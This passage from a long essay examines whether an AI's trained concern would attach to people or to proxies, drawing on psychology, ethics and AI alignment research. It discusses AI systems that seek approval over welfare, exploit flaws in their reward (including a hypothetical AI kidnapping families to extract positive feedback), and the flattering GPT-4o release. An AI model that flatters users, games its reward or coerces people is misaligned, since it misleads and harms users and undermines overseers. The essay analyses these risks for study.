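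The lesson did not significantly change how upset, sympathetic and touched participants said they felt. Among those who read about Rokia, the correlation between feelings and donations was 0.55 without the lesson and 0.34 with it. People seem to have kept the feeling but acted differently, though each group had only about 30 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate change in feeling.

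Three further experiments supported the result. In one, Small and colleagues reworded the lesson to stress how little people give to statistical victims, in case the original wording had implied that people gave too much to Rokia. Statistical victims still received no more. In another, adding the statistics to Rokia's letter reduced the average gift from $2.38 to $1.43. In the last, people gave less to Rokia after doing arithmetic than after describing their feelings about words such as "baby", but neither task changed how much they gave in response to statistics.

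These findings now look doubtful. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, repeated two of the experiments using hypothetical donations and found no sign that people favoured the identified victim. They estimated that the type of victim explained none of the variation in giving, with a 95 per cent confidence interval that reached only 0.3 per cent. The lesson therefore had no bias to correct. Because the donations cost participants nothing, this was not an exact test of how people give real money.

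Other research suggests that the effect is small or absent. A 2016 meta-analysis of 41 results by Lee and Feeley found an average correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping, which explains 0.25% of the variation in helping. The effect seemed reliable mainly for appeals like Rokia's, with a photograph of a single poor child who was not to blame. When Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same data, they found moderate evidence that positive results were more likely to be published. Correcting for this reduced the correlation to 0.002. Feldman lists further null results, including three studies by Moche and Västfjäll with 1,508 participants in total.

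So the best-known evidence that insight makes people withdraw care without redirecting it is weak. The same failures also count slightly against the second premise of the argument about AI, because if a child's face and name hardly affect what people give, human concern for strangers depends less on such cues than psychologists believed.

### Whether to act on empathy

The psychologist Paul Bloom drew on the identifiable victim effect in his 2016 book *Against Empathy*. He uses "empathy" to mean feeling what one thinks another person feels, and compares it to a spotlight that picks out one person and leaves everyone else in the dark. He argues that empathy favours people who are attractive, nearby or similar to ourselves, and that it is insensitive to how many people are affected. Bloom prefers compassion, a concern for others' welfare that does not require sharing their feelings, and he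 wants reasoning to guide it.

One of Bloom's examples does not depend on the identifiable victim effect. Daniel Batson and his colleagues told people about Sheri Summers, an invented ten-year-old with a fatal illness who was waiting for treatment. Participants who first imagined how she felt were more willing to move her up the waiting list, ahead of children with a stronger claim. Bloom in effect advises people to keep feeling empathy but not to let it decide whom they help.

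In 2011, however, Daryl Cameron and Keith Payne found that people felt less compassion for eight suffering children than for one mainly when they expected a request for money. This suggests that people may dampen their feelings to avoid an expensive request, and that the narrowness Bloom describes is partly a choice. If so, more reasoning might not help, because people can use it to find excuses. *Reasoning to Justify Eating Animals Varies With Age* describes research in which adults who say they oppose harming animals but eat them attribute less intelligence and capacity for feeling to farmed animals, which makes the conflict easier to live with. Reflection can therefore move people away from a being's interests as well as towards them.

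### Choosing between people and animals

The children who valued a dog's life as much as a person's may seem to have made a mistake that people correct as they grow up. In that study, *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do* (2021), Wilks, Caviola, Kahane and Bloom asked 207 children and 222 adults which of two sinking boats they would save. Participants could also say that they couldn't decide.

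| Choice | Children | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| One person rather than one dog | 35% | 85% |
| One dog rather than one person | 28% | 8% |
| One person rather than one pig | 57% | 93% |
| One pig rather than one person | 18% | 3% |

When one boat held a person and the other held a hundred dogs, 71 per cent of children saved the dogs and 61 per cent of adults saved the person. The adult figure is well below the "almost all" in the study's summary.

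Adults and children gave similar ratings of how clever people, dogs and pigs are and how much each can suffer, so knowledge about animals does not explain why the two groups differed. In a second experiment, participants said what a man who always does the right thing would choose. The pattern was much the same, which shows that the children were not just expressing a fondness for dogs. The children's preference for people did not rise significantly between the ages of five and nine, so Wilks and Caviola suspect that the adult preference develops in adolescence.

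In *Becoming Speciesist*, Caviola, Wilks and colleagues (2025) tested whether adults favour humans more than children do because adults value intelligence more. They told American and Spanish participants about a magical snowfall that had made some monkeys very clever and left some people unable to speak or plan. Children were still less inclined than adults to favour humans, whatever the intelligence of the monkey or the person. *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?* likewise finds that people grant humans more protection even when the animal has greater mental capacities.

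These studies suggest that a society can teach its members to put humans first, but they don't show that anyone reached this view by reflection. Philosophers who have reflected on it at length often reject it. Peter Singer, for instance, regards a preference for one's own species as a prejudice like racism, so he would say that the adults are the ones who are wrong.

An AI's concern for humans would also depend on which rule it learned. Adults might be following the rule "favour humans" or the rule "favour your own kind", and a human following either one would favour humans. An AI that learned to favour its own kind would favour other AIs.

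### What the origin of a value implies

A *debunking argument* is an attempt to undermine a belief by explaining where it came from. The most discussed example about values is in Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). She argues against realism, the view that some things are good or bad whatever anyone's attitude to them. She says natural selection has hugely influenced what people value. Parents who saw a reason to look after their children left more descendants than parents who didn't, so nearly everyone now sees such a reason. A realist has to explain how this influence relates to the independent truth about value, and Street thinks both possible answers fail.

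- Suppose there is no relation. It would then be an extraordinary coincidence if selection had given people true values. Someone who sets out for Bermuda and lets the wind and tides steer is unlikely to arrive.
- Suppose there is a relation, because ancestors who grasped the truth about value survived better. Street considers this poor science. A simpler explanation is that certain attitudes led people to have more surviving children, whether or not the attitudes were true.

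Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, defends the idea that moral attitudes track moral facts and argues that the three main objections to it are flawed. David Enoch argued in 2010 that if survival is at least somewhat good, then selection, which favours valuing whatever promotes survival, will have pushed people's values roughly toward the truth. Street answers that this kind of reply assumes a value of the very sort in question. A realist may also say that value depends on how experiences feel but not on what anyone believes about them, so a baby's pain would be bad because of how it feels to the baby.

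Even if Street is right, parents have no reason to stop loving their children. Street concludes that realism about value is false and that value depends on people's attitudes. If so, the fact that those attitudes evolved is no objection to them.

Debunking also gives no one a reason to move their care from a substitute to its original target. Selection tracked the truth about value no better when it made people love their own babies than when the same disposition led them to love pugs, so an argument from origins would undermine both loves or neither. Similarly, an AI that learned how training had produced its attachment to a substitute would know that training would have produced an attachment to people in the same way.

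If realism is true, a very intelligent AI could discover that people matter, but this offers more hope only if the discovery would also motivate the AI. Philosophers disagree about whether recognising that something is good necessarily gives an agent any motive to promote it.

### Frankfurt and Korsgaard on endorsement

If the origin of an attachment does not settle whether to keep it, the person's own view of the attachment might. Harry Frankfurt proposed in 1971 that persons are distinguished by having desires about their own desires. He described two drug addicts who both crave the drug. One wishes that the craving did not move him, and experiences it as a force acting against his will. The other, the willing addict, endorses his craving and would want it back if it faded, although it is no better for him than the other man's.

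Frankfurt later applied this idea to love in *The Reasons of Love* (2004), arguing that people usually value their children because they love them, rather than loving them because they have judged them to be valuable. On his account, a person who loves wholeheartedly has no wish to love differently and needs no further justification. This describes adoptive parents well, but it would describe an AI devoted to Habryka's idealised humans equally well, because Frankfurt's test is whether the agent's desires are consistent with one another, not whether they have the right object.

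Christine Korsgaard's account is more demanding. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) she wrote that a reflective being can step back from any desire and ask whether that desire is a reason to act. The being answers by consulting its "practical identity", a description under which it values itself, such as being a doctor or somebody's mother. In her view, a mother is obliged to stay with her child because, if she abandoned the child, she could no longer think of herself in the way that made her life worth living.

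An AI that identified itself as the guardian of its substitute could pass Korsgaard's test as described so far, but she argued that reflection must go further. Particular identities matter to us only because we are beings who need reasons to act, so anyone who values anything must value being such a creature. She held that consistency then requires valuing the same capacity in others. If that is right, an AI that reflected carefully would come to respect people, whatever its training had led it to care about.

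In a reply published in the same book, G. A. Cohen objected that a Mafia member can also have a practical identity, built on strength and a code of honour, and can feel bound by it to do terrible things. Korsgaard accepted that the man has a kind of obligation but thought that further reflection would require him to give up the role. Her argument is weakest where it moves from valuing one's own capacity to reason to valuing everyone else's, since it seems possible to do the first without the second. Korsgaard replied that reasons are essentially shared, as the meanings of words are, but many philosophers remain unconvinced. Her argument is probably the best hope for showing that reflection alone would correct a misdirected AI, but it is too disputed to rely on.

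### Why understanding the target need not change the aim

Biologists have known fairly precisely since the 1960s what selection favours. People who learn this do not adopt spreading their genes as a goal. Couples who understand Hamilton's rule still use contraception, and few men try to donate as much sperm as they can. They judge the goal by what they already care about, and it has little appeal to them.

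The same reasoning can be set out for an AI. Suppose it ranks its plans by S, a measure of how good each plan is for the substitute, while its designers wanted it to use T, a measure of how good each plan is for people. Let s be the plan that scores highest on S, and t the plan that scores highest on T. If the AI adopted T as its aim, it would carry out t. But it has to decide whether to adopt T by using its present aim, and by definition

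S(t) ≤ S(s).

The AI can therefore never see changing its aim as an improvement. With perfect knowledge of T, it could work out what t is, and even predict that its designers would be horrified by s, but this would not make t any more attractive to it.

The result is different if the AI already gives some weight to people. Suppose it ranks plans by S + wT, where S is a plan's score for the substitute, T is its score for people, and w is the weight on people. If s scores 10 for the substitute and 0 for people, while t scores 4 and 10, the AI will prefer t only if 4 + 10w is more than 10, so w has to be above 0.6. But if a compromise plan scores 9.9 for the substitute and 5 for people, the AI will prefer it to s as long as w is above 0.02. Whether a little concern would protect people therefore depends on whether there are compromises that take very little from the substitute. This was the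 main point of disagreement between Christiano, who was hopeful, and Soares, who feared that a close rival would absorb all the resources.

Reflection can still change people a great deal, because their values often conflict. Small and colleagues describe an experiment by Linda Skitka and others in which participants decided whether people with AIDS should get subsidised treatment. When distracted, both liberals and conservatives gave less to patients they blamed for becoming infected. When they could pay full attention, liberals treated the blamed patients as generously as the others, while conservatives still gave them less. The two groups had the same opportunity to think but reached different conclusions because their values differed.

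The comparison with evolution is incomplete because an AI's designers have intentions and evolution does not. People often respect the intentions of those who shaped them. A woman who learns why her grandmother insisted on a custom, for example, may drop the custom but keep its purpose. An AI might likewise treat its designers' intentions as a reason to revise its aim, but only if it already cared about its designers or had been trained by them to defer to them.

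### Caring about what another being wants

Christiano and Habryka disagreed over whether kindness would survive reflection, and the answer may depend partly on what the kindness is directed at. An agent that cares about how a being looks can ignore what the being wants, whereas one that cares about the being's wishes has a reason to find out when it has misunderstood them.

Until the 1980s, surgeons often operated on newborns with little or no anaesthetic. They worried that the drugs were dangerous, and many believed that newborns hardly felt pain. In 1987 Kanwaljeet Anand and his colleagues reported that premature babies who received a strong painkiller during heart surgery had weaker stress responses and fewer complications. Practice changed over the following years. The doctors already wanted what was good for the babies, so better information improved their care.

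Surgeons had also been giving these babies drugs that paralysed their muscles. A doctor who cared only about keeping a baby quiet and still would have had no reason to change, because the drugs already did that. This suggests that an AI's response to complaints could help distinguish the two kinds of concern. An AI that cares about people's wishes would learn from a complaint, while one that cares about signs of contentment would only try to prevent it.

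The reply therefore works against mistakes about what a being wants, but much less well against mistakes about which beings to care for. If a warbler raising a cuckoo chick paid close attention to what the chick needed, it would be an even better parent to the cuckoo. Similarly, an AI devoted to idealised humans might consult them constantly and correct every misunderstanding, but this would give it no reason to consult the people now alive.

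People sometimes widen the range of beings they care about. Often they had excluded a group because of a false belief, such as that its members felt less pain, and the exclusion became hard to defend once they knew better. A very knowledgeable AI would have few such beliefs. If it excluded people, it would probably do so because it did not care about them, and learning more facts would not change that.

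Concern for wishes can also fail if it is concern for satisfied wishes in general. An AI with that aim could satisfy more wishes by creating billions of beings who are easy to please than by helping people, whose wishes are hard to satisfy and often conflict. Dog breeders have done something similar by producing animals that suit small flats and busy owners. But if an AI cares about the wishes of particular people who already exist, nearly all of them would object to being replaced, and their objections would count against replacing them.

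The reply is therefore a serious objection to the idea that an AI would start by caring about living people and then trade them for something better, but it doesn't apply to an AI that never cared about living people in the first place. If they told such an AI that its designers had meant something else, it could agree and still go on serving the substitute it cares about.

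## Whether care learned from data works like care triggered by cues

Reflection may not redirect an AI's concern, so much depends on what training first attaches that concern to. The examples of cuckoos and gull chicks suggest that training would attach it to a set of cues. The main objection is that animals rely on cues because genes are limited in what they can do, and that training does not have this limit.

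### What genes can respond to

Alex Turner and Quintin Pope are AI researchers known for shard theory, an approach to finding common ground between AI training and how people learn during their lives. *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (Turner 2022) begins with programmers who want to train an AI that values trees. The AI will presumably learn what a tree is, but before training nobody knows which of its connections will encode the concept. The programmers therefore can't write a program in advance that finds the concept and rewards the AI for thinking about trees.

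The same difficulty applies to genes and the brain. Children learn the concept of family, and it probably doesn't form in a predictable group of nerve cells. Turner infers that genes cannot specify a circuit that fires whenever a person thinks about their family, or one that distinguishes reality from fiction. If he is right, no inborn mechanism could stop readers from pitying a fictional character such as Anna Karenina.

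By contrast, the nerve cells at the back of the eye are in predictable places. Turner accepts that genes could connect them to a detector for cute faces that triggers reward. That would be cue-triggered care of the kind Lorenz described.

One reply is that concepts might form in roughly the same place in every brain, so an inborn circuit could detect them there. Turner answers that people blind from birth develop very different functional areas. A circuit wired to the usual place would miss their concept of a person, and they would lack any concern for others that depended on that circuit. He put the chance that genes can access several interesting mental events at under 4 per cent, raised it to 8 per cent after a discussion with another researcher, and later lowered it to 3 per cent.

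A language model develops in a different order. Developers first train it to predict huge amounts of text, then shape its behavior, often using human ratings. By then it may already represent what people mean by "human". The later training can adjust connections throughout the network, including those that encode this concept, so it could attach concern to the concept itself.

### How genes might reach learned concepts indirectly

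Genes may be less limited than this suggests. In a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, Pope described an experiment in which researchers sprayed very salty water into rats' mouths, and the rats learned to avoid the sprayer. The researchers then injected the rats with a compound that imitates severe salt deprivation. The rats went straight to the sprayer, although they had only ever had an unpleasant taste from it.

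Pope proposes that genes set up a part of the rat's brain to predict the taste of salt. This predictor becomes linked to anything the rat learns comes before that taste, such as a laboratory sprayer. When the rat's body runs short of salt, an inborn rule makes anything linked to the predictor attractive. Genes can therefore influence how an animal responds to an object none of its ancestors met, as long as the animal has learned to associate that object with something its senses can detect.

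A commenter on Turner's essay calls a similar process "proxy matching" and gives imprinting as an example. A newly hatched chick has a crude circuit that responds to something large that moves and stays nearby. That object is usually a parent, and the chick's brain learns to recognise it in detail. Afterwards the chick follows only its parents or a very good imitation, but during the early period it can become attached to a person or a glider.

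Turner replied to another commenter that imprinting depends on things the senses detect directly, so it doesn't show that genes can find an abstract concept. That seems right, but genes may not need to find the concept if a cue can guide the brain as it forms one. The animal's mistakes then depend on what is present while it learns. A chick that follows a glider has learned well but from the wrong example, like the parents in Lotem's model that learn from a cuckoo.

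### Cues and concepts in human care

Human care seems to combine cues and concepts in this way. The psychologists Mark Johnson and John Morton argued that newborns prefer face-like patterns before they have learned what faces look like, and that this preference directs their attention to the faces they then learn. Pope told AXRP he suspects that a similar bias in where infants look affects what they learn about, and so which values they are likely to form. Another commenter on Turner's essay describes a parallel theory about fear, in which people are born tending to notice snake-like and spider-like shapes and then easily learn to fear those animals.

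People also need cues to recognise their siblings, since nobody can perceive relatedness. In 2007 Debra Lieberman, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides proposed that one cue is how long two people lived together as children. Unrelated children who grow up in the same home also provide this cue, so adoptive siblings who have always known that they are unrelated may still regard each other as brother and sister and find the thought of a romance repellent. Relatives who grow up apart may lack that aversion even after they learn that they are related.

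Steven Byrnes, who studies how the brain learns with AI safety in mind, has a more detailed account. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), he imagines that an all-powerful being offers him a button. Pressing it would destroy a planet of billions of happy aliens, too far away ever to affect him, and in return his spouse would get a small bubble tea. He would refuse, even if the aliens had no faces and communicated by gurgling. They would show none of the cues to which his brain evolved to respond, yet he would care about them. Byrnes explains this in three steps:

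1. Inborn detectors low in the brain respond to human faces, voices and touch.
2. While they are active, another part of the brain learns what else indicates that a person is present and how that person is doing.
3. While they are inactive, that learning stops, but what the brain has already learned still works. It can respond to the mere thought of somebody suffering.

The third step explains why people don't unlearn compassion when nobody is around. Byrnes contrasts this with an AI whose reward depends only on its visible behaviour. Each time the AI breaks a rule without getting caught, it learns that it can gain by doing so. Byrnes, however, would feel bad about the aliens even if nobody ever found out.

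Much of this sketch of how the brain might work is unproven. If it is roughly right, people learn from cues whom to care about, but can later come to care about beings without those cues. That weakens the second premise of the argument about AI, that care goes to whatever shows the cue. It is also a reason to expect people to make different mistakes than warblers do.

### Whether evolution is a fair comparison

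Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) rejects the comparison with evolution altogether. It disputes the idea that an AI's abilities will suddenly surge, as human abilities did after culture appeared, and outpace efforts to control it. Natural selection changes genes once a generation, while a brain, even at two updates a second, makes about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years. All of that learning disappears at death except what culture has passed on. Selection therefore shapes a learning process, which in turn shapes a person's values, whereas gradient descent, the usual procedure for training an AI, directly changes the network that will have the values.

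On this view, each person learns afresh which foods to want, so it is a mistake to say that evolution trained people to want nourishing food and that they then went wrong when they met ice cream. Somebody who grows up with ice cream and enjoys it learns to want more, as one would expect of a learner rewarded for eating it. Pope compares people who lived on the savannah and people alive now to two separate training runs, not to one trained system in two settings.

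This objection is strongest for tastes that people acquire. A gull chick that pecks at a striped rod soon after hatching has had little time to learn. Selection must therefore have set its response fairly directly, so the rod really is a new input to an existing system. But the limits on what genes can specify apply most clearly to responses like the chick's.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who founded the AI company Mechanize, make the same distinction between selection and training in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, their reply to people who say the company's work will destroy the world. They consider human learning a much closer parallel to gradient descent than natural selection is. They argue that a child who grows up in a culture where everybody thinks it immoral to lend money at interest will predictably think so too. Values take hold as intended in this example, but they don't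 always. In medieval Europe, where the Church condemned interest, merchants devised contracts that earned much the same return under another name. Some people had evidently learned a narrower rule than their teachers intended.

Byrnes also prefers the comparison with learning, but is less reassured by it. He imagines a designer called Ev who builds the first human brains 100,000 years ago and wants their owners to have many descendants. She gives them a powerful way of learning and some sensible drives, such as a dislike of pain, a taste for sugar and an urge to explore. After testing them on the savannah, she leaves them alone. Their descendants take drugs to suppress the appetite she gave them and satisfy their urge to explore with video games. These results would surprise her, even though no process like natural selection was involved. AI developers are like Ev when they design a reward,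 but they can keep watching and intervening for longer than she did.

Others think the analogy with evolution is sound and supports optimism. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* points out that human intelligence greatly increased the success of human genes, which is natural selection's only measure. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* argues that if the analogy holds, AIs should be much more likely to do what they were selected for. But a species' genes can succeed even when much of its care is misdirected. Reed warblers have survived, though some of them spend the summer feeding cuckoos. Similarly, good average results in the conditions that shaped an AI would not show whether its concern will include the people hoping for its protection.

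Pope's position goes further than his argument requires. In a comment on *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, he also rejects attempts to "rescue" evolution as an informative analogy for other aspects of AI development. But his rule is to drop a comparison when its mechanism doesn't carry over, and at least one mechanism does carry over from evolution to AI training. Selection and training both act on what a system does, so neither can distinguish between two motives that have always produced the same behaviour.

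### Cheap mechanisms and ambiguous examples

Yudkowsky and Soares defend the analogy in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, another part of the online material for their book. They argue that squirrels hoard nuts because they have an urge to, and probably not because they foresee the winter. Planning for winter takes a brain that can connect cold, hunger and mating, and squirrels' ancestors had to survive before any of them had such a brain. Beavers similarly plug holes when they hear running water, but ignore visible leaks that researchers have silenced.

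Yudkowsky and Soares expect gradient descent to strengthen whatever mechanism most easily improves an AI's behaviour at the time, even if it is a crude drive. They suggest that chatbots acquired something like an urge to flatter because training often rewarded flattery. A chatbot that wanted to help would praise people only when praise was useful to them.

The squirrel is a poor match for a language model in one respect, because its ancestors needed the behaviour before they could understand it, whereas a language model acquires much of its understanding first. If a network already represents what a human is, using that concept might be easier than building a new set of cues. But this advantage depends on how developers train the system. Pope welcomed an experiment in which researchers marked text as good or bad from the start of training, because he thinks brains also get rewards throughout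 life. An AI trained that way might form some dispositions before it forms a concept of a person.

Their other argument applies even to an AI with excellent concepts. Suppose that H is the aim of helping people, and R is the aim of getting people to say that it helped. By Bayes' theorem,

odds of H over R after training = odds before × P(ratings | H) / P(ratings | R).

If both aims lead to the same behaviour and the same ratings, the fraction equals 1, so more ratings don't change the odds. Which aim the network acquires then depends on which is easier to learn.

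Raters' mistakes make the problem worse, especially when they follow a pattern. Suppose that out of 1,000 ratings, 50 wrongly favour an answer because it sounds confident. An AI that aims for approval can match all 1,000, while one that aims to help matches 950. With ten times as much data of this kind, the gap would grow from 50 ratings to 500. Random mistakes would do less harm because no AI could predict them.

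A similar dispute appears in the comments on Pope's *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*. Pope's lesson from ice cream was "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions." One commenter replied that an AI might find a bad action only after training, in a world unlike the one it was trained in. Another described two functions, f and g, that give the same answers on every training example but different answers later. A developer who wants g has to think of the examples that would rule out f.

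I think this holds despite Turner's objection. An AI could represent humans perfectly and still have learned to care about their approval instead, because it can represent approval well too. Having accurate concepts makes an AI less likely to care about crude cues, but it doesn't determine which of those concepts the AI cares about.

### Why Soares expects no human kind of niceness

In *Niceness is unnatural* (2022), Soares separately argues that people are kind because kindness helped their ancestors have more children, probably by making them easier to trust as allies. Other traits could have done the same. A mind might earn trust through a long record of honesty, or by letting others inspect its reasoning, without caring about anyone.

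Minds that adopt some of their allies' aims can still differ in many details, such as how long their patience lasts, which kinds of cheating they notice and what sort of power corrupts them. Soares thinks the human version depends on how ancestral people lived and how their brains work. For example, people may understand others with the same machinery they use to understand themselves, so that imagining someone else's pain is itself painful. An AI might predict human pain accurately without anything similar happening in it.

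Soares also worries about what an AI would do if it noticed that its concern was inconsistent. Suppose it is nice only when a smiling person is in front of its camera. It could extend its niceness to people it can't see, or conclude that the niceness was a quirk and remove it. Soares says such examples are individually implausible, and uses them to show how much could depend on small details.

His argument makes it doubtful that any capable mind trained among others would become kind. It is less decisive for a system that learns from a vast amount of human writing, because the writing is full of examples of kindness and the system doesn't have to reinvent it. Pope told AXRP that brains and language models learn in much the same way, mostly by prediction with a smaller amount of reward. But a system can predict what a kind person would write without being kind, and Soares's point about pain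 would still apply to it.

### Four differences between selection and training

Pope and Barnett and colleagues emphasise that selection adjusts genes, while gradient descent adjusts the finished network. This difference makes it less likely that an AI's concern will attach to a cue as crude as an open red mouth. But it doesn't make concern for people more likely than concern for their approval, because training still scores only what the AI does.

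The amount of information matters as well. *The heritability of human values* includes a comment that people have about 25,000 genes and 100 trillion connections between brain cells, or 4 billion connections per gene. The commenter guesses that the inborn reward system would take thousands of lines to describe, while an adult's desires would take millions or billions.

Human ratings may also carry little information. Choosing the better of two answers provides at most one bit, so a million choices provide at most 125 kilobytes. But if a network already has a million concepts, 20 bits are enough to pick out one of them (2²⁰ is slightly more than a million). So ratings could be more than enough to attach concern to the concept "human", provided that some of the rated examples distinguish it from similar concepts. This again suggests that concern would attach to a concept rather than a crude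 cue, but it doesn't settle which of several similar concepts that would be.

Developers can also correct errors much faster than selection can. Barnett and colleagues say that language models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, saw what went wrong and fixed it. They expect many stages between a powerless AI and one that could take over the world, with chances to correct problems at each. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the methods must work the first time on an AI strong enough to resist correction.

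Whichever side is right about the timing, correction should work best on errors that people can see. Raters would quickly notice if an AI treated shop dummies as people, but they would tend to overlook the mistakes of an AI that cared about approval. Later correction should therefore remove crude errors, so that a larger share of the remaining ones are subtle.

The biggest difference between the cuckoo case and ordinary training is exploitation. Cuckoo chicks evolved to extract care, while most training examples have no such purpose, so extreme misdirection is less likely. But the AI itself can become an exploiter. Byrnes points out that continued learning pushes an AI to fit its reward more closely, including the reward's mistakes. If it were rewarded for positive feedback, it might kidnap people's families to force them to give it. The developers would then be like the warbler feeding a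 cuckoo chick, rewarding a signal that something else had learned to produce. This makes the AI more likely to develop concern for approval, and the danger grows as it gets better at finding mistakes in its reward.

### The errors that each kind of care should produce

Byrnes describes a dilemma for developers in which each option risks a different error. If they let an AI's desires keep adapting to its reward, the AI will tend to exploit flaws in the reward. If they stop the adaptation early, the AI keeps desires built on the concepts it had at that point and has to apply them to cases that nobody anticipated. He has no solution and calls the choice "pick your poison".

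In cue-triggered care, the amount of care depends on a score for the features that the carer perceives. Two beings with the same score get the same care, whatever they are, and a being that scores higher than any real person may get more care than a person would. Concept-mediated care depends on how probable it is, given everything the carer knows, that the being belongs to some category, such as people. A probability can't exceed 1, so once the carer is certain that somebody is a person, bigger eyes or a sweeter voice don't increase the care.

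| Case | Cue-triggered care | Concept-mediated care |
|---|---|---|
| A lifelike doll | Continues after the carer learns the truth | Stops when the carer learns the truth |
| An exaggerated face or voice | May exceed care for a real person | No more than for a real person |
| A real person who shows few cues, such as someone far away | Weak | Full, if the carer knows the person exists |
| An unfamiliar being, such as a computer copy of a human mind | Depends on how it looks and sounds | Depends on whether K includes it |
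| The carer revises its idea of what a person is | Little change | May move to different beings |

By these tests, the gull chick's behaviour closely fits the first column of predictions. The police officer in Keene fitted the first column until he recognised the doll, and then fitted the second. Adults who save a human stranger rather than a hundred dogs seem to be applying a category.

Concept-mediated care can still go badly wrong if the concept K differs from the target. "People who can say what they want" would leave out babies. "Anything with a human mind" might include copies of people run on computers, which an AI could produce in huge numbers. If it cared equally about each of 8 billion living people and a trillion copies, living people would receive about 0.8 per cent of its concern. That would be displacement, even though the AI would not prefer any copy to any person.

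The table also assumes that membership of K is all or nothing. If an AI instead cared more about beings that seemed to it better examples of a person, exaggeration would become possible again, much as a trained network can respond most strongly to a signal beyond any it was rewarded for. Habryka's idealised human requires something like this. A concept of "human" in the network therefore doesn't rule out exaggeration unless the AI's concern also levels off once it is sure that somebody is a person.

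An AI that cared about approval could pass every test in the table as long as its raters knew the right answer. Exposing it would require a case where the raters were wrong and the AI knew it, such as a medicine that patients praised even though it was slowly harming them.

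## Experiments on trained AI systems

Training favoured users' approval over their welfare in a real product in April 2025, when OpenAI released a chatbot that flattered people.

### Flattery

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. Users soon posted conversations in which it praised absurd business plans and congratulated people who said they had stopped taking their medication. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. In early May it explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. Before the release, some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. But the automatic tests looked good, users in a small trial liked the new version, and none of the tests that could stop a release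 measured flattery.

The GPT-4o episode shows the approval error in a real product, because training increased the number of people who liked an answer but made some of the answers worse for them. The episode tested a scoring function rather than care, and it doesn't show whether GPT-4o had any aim of its own.

Later in 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues measured flattery more systematically in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. They found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did, even when the user described deceiving or hurting somebody. In experiments with 1,604 participants, people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became surer that they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. They also rated the model's answers as better and trusted it more. Developers have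 since replaced those models, but the participants' preference for flattery is more lasting and will affect any model trained on ratings like theirs.

### Scores that rise while quality falls

People also reward features that they don't mention. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 29,347 answers from 21 language models, which 1,396 people had rated in late 2023. Before rating them, the participants said how much they valued qualities such as helpfulness and factual accuracy. They were not asked about length, formatting or the language of refusals, yet these were at least as closely associated with the ratings as text measures of the qualities they were asked about. This doesn't prove that the participants made a mistake, because longer answers may contain more information. Those who asked for shorter answers in their written comments gave length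 less weight, so they had some insight into their own taste.

A reward model trained on such ratings can learn to reward these features too, and a language model trained against it will then use them to raise its score. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). Paying people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it, then either selected answers that the smaller models scored highly or trained a language model to produce them. At first, the large model's scores rose too. With further selection or training, the smaller models' scores kept rising while the large model's scores fell.

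In the simplest version, a language model writes n answers and the imitator picks the best. Let d measure how far this moves the chosen answers from the model's usual ones. (It is the square root of a standard statistical distance, which here equals ln n − (n − 1)/n.) Gao and his colleagues found that the large model's score, measured from its starting point, closely followed

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where α is the initial rate of improvement and β reflects the imitator's errors. The score peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it started at twice that distance. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, choosing from 10 answers gives a score of 0.83 and choosing from about 150 gives the maximum of 1. With a thousand answers the score is 0.95, and with a million it is 0.38.

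The damage therefore appeared gradually, and it appeared later when the imitators were larger and trained on more data. This is exaggeration in a scoring function, like a bird's preference for an oversized egg, but the experiment involved no object of care. The "true" score also came from another network, which may have had its own errors.

Finding out what a reward model rewards is still difficult. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations of why a reward model scored one answer above another by rewriting the answers. If an explanation is right, adding the feature it names to the lower-scoring answer should raise that answer's score, and removing the feature from the higher-scoring answer should lower that answer's score. GPT-4o's explanations passed both tests only 35 to 38 per cent of the time, depending on the reward model. A smaller language model that He and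 colleagues trained for the task did better, reaching 48 per cent at best. Some failures may be due to poor rewriting.

He and colleagues then picked out features that seemed irrelevant to quality and added them to answers that people had rejected. They retrained the reward model to keep preferring the better answers, and report that this made it harder to exploit with little loss of general ability. The method can correct only for features that somebody has identified, which fits the expectation that later correction removes visible errors and leaves subtle ones.

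### Images and phrases made to be preferred

In their simplest method, Gao and his colleagues only chose among answers a model had already written. A search that can alter an input directly may move much further from ordinary examples.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026) describes a search for whatever language models prefer most. The researchers optimized text to be chosen when a model had to pick between two options, and did the same with 256-by-256-pixel images. They call the results "euphorics". The images look like noise to people, but when the researchers asked models what was in them, the answers included kittens, baby pandas and "a smiling woman holding a laughing baby". One text euphoric lists pleasant sensations, including children's laughter, the smell of fresh bread and a loved one's hand. Models chose such text over saving a human life in settings that the researchers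 call contrived.

The researchers had several checks on whether the euphorics did more than win that one kind of choice:

- The training used only the choices, but the euphorics also made models report greater wellbeing and write more positive answers.
- According to Fortune (2026), a model that had seen a euphoric image was less likely to end a conversation when it could.
- Reversing the procedure produced inputs with the opposite effect.
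- The euphorics did not reduce performance on ordinary tasks.

These checks are good evidence of a broad effect, but an image that makes a model's language generally more cheerful might pass all of them. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), which assesses the evidence, notes that the researchers claim only "functional pleasure and pain" and take no position on whether models feel anything.

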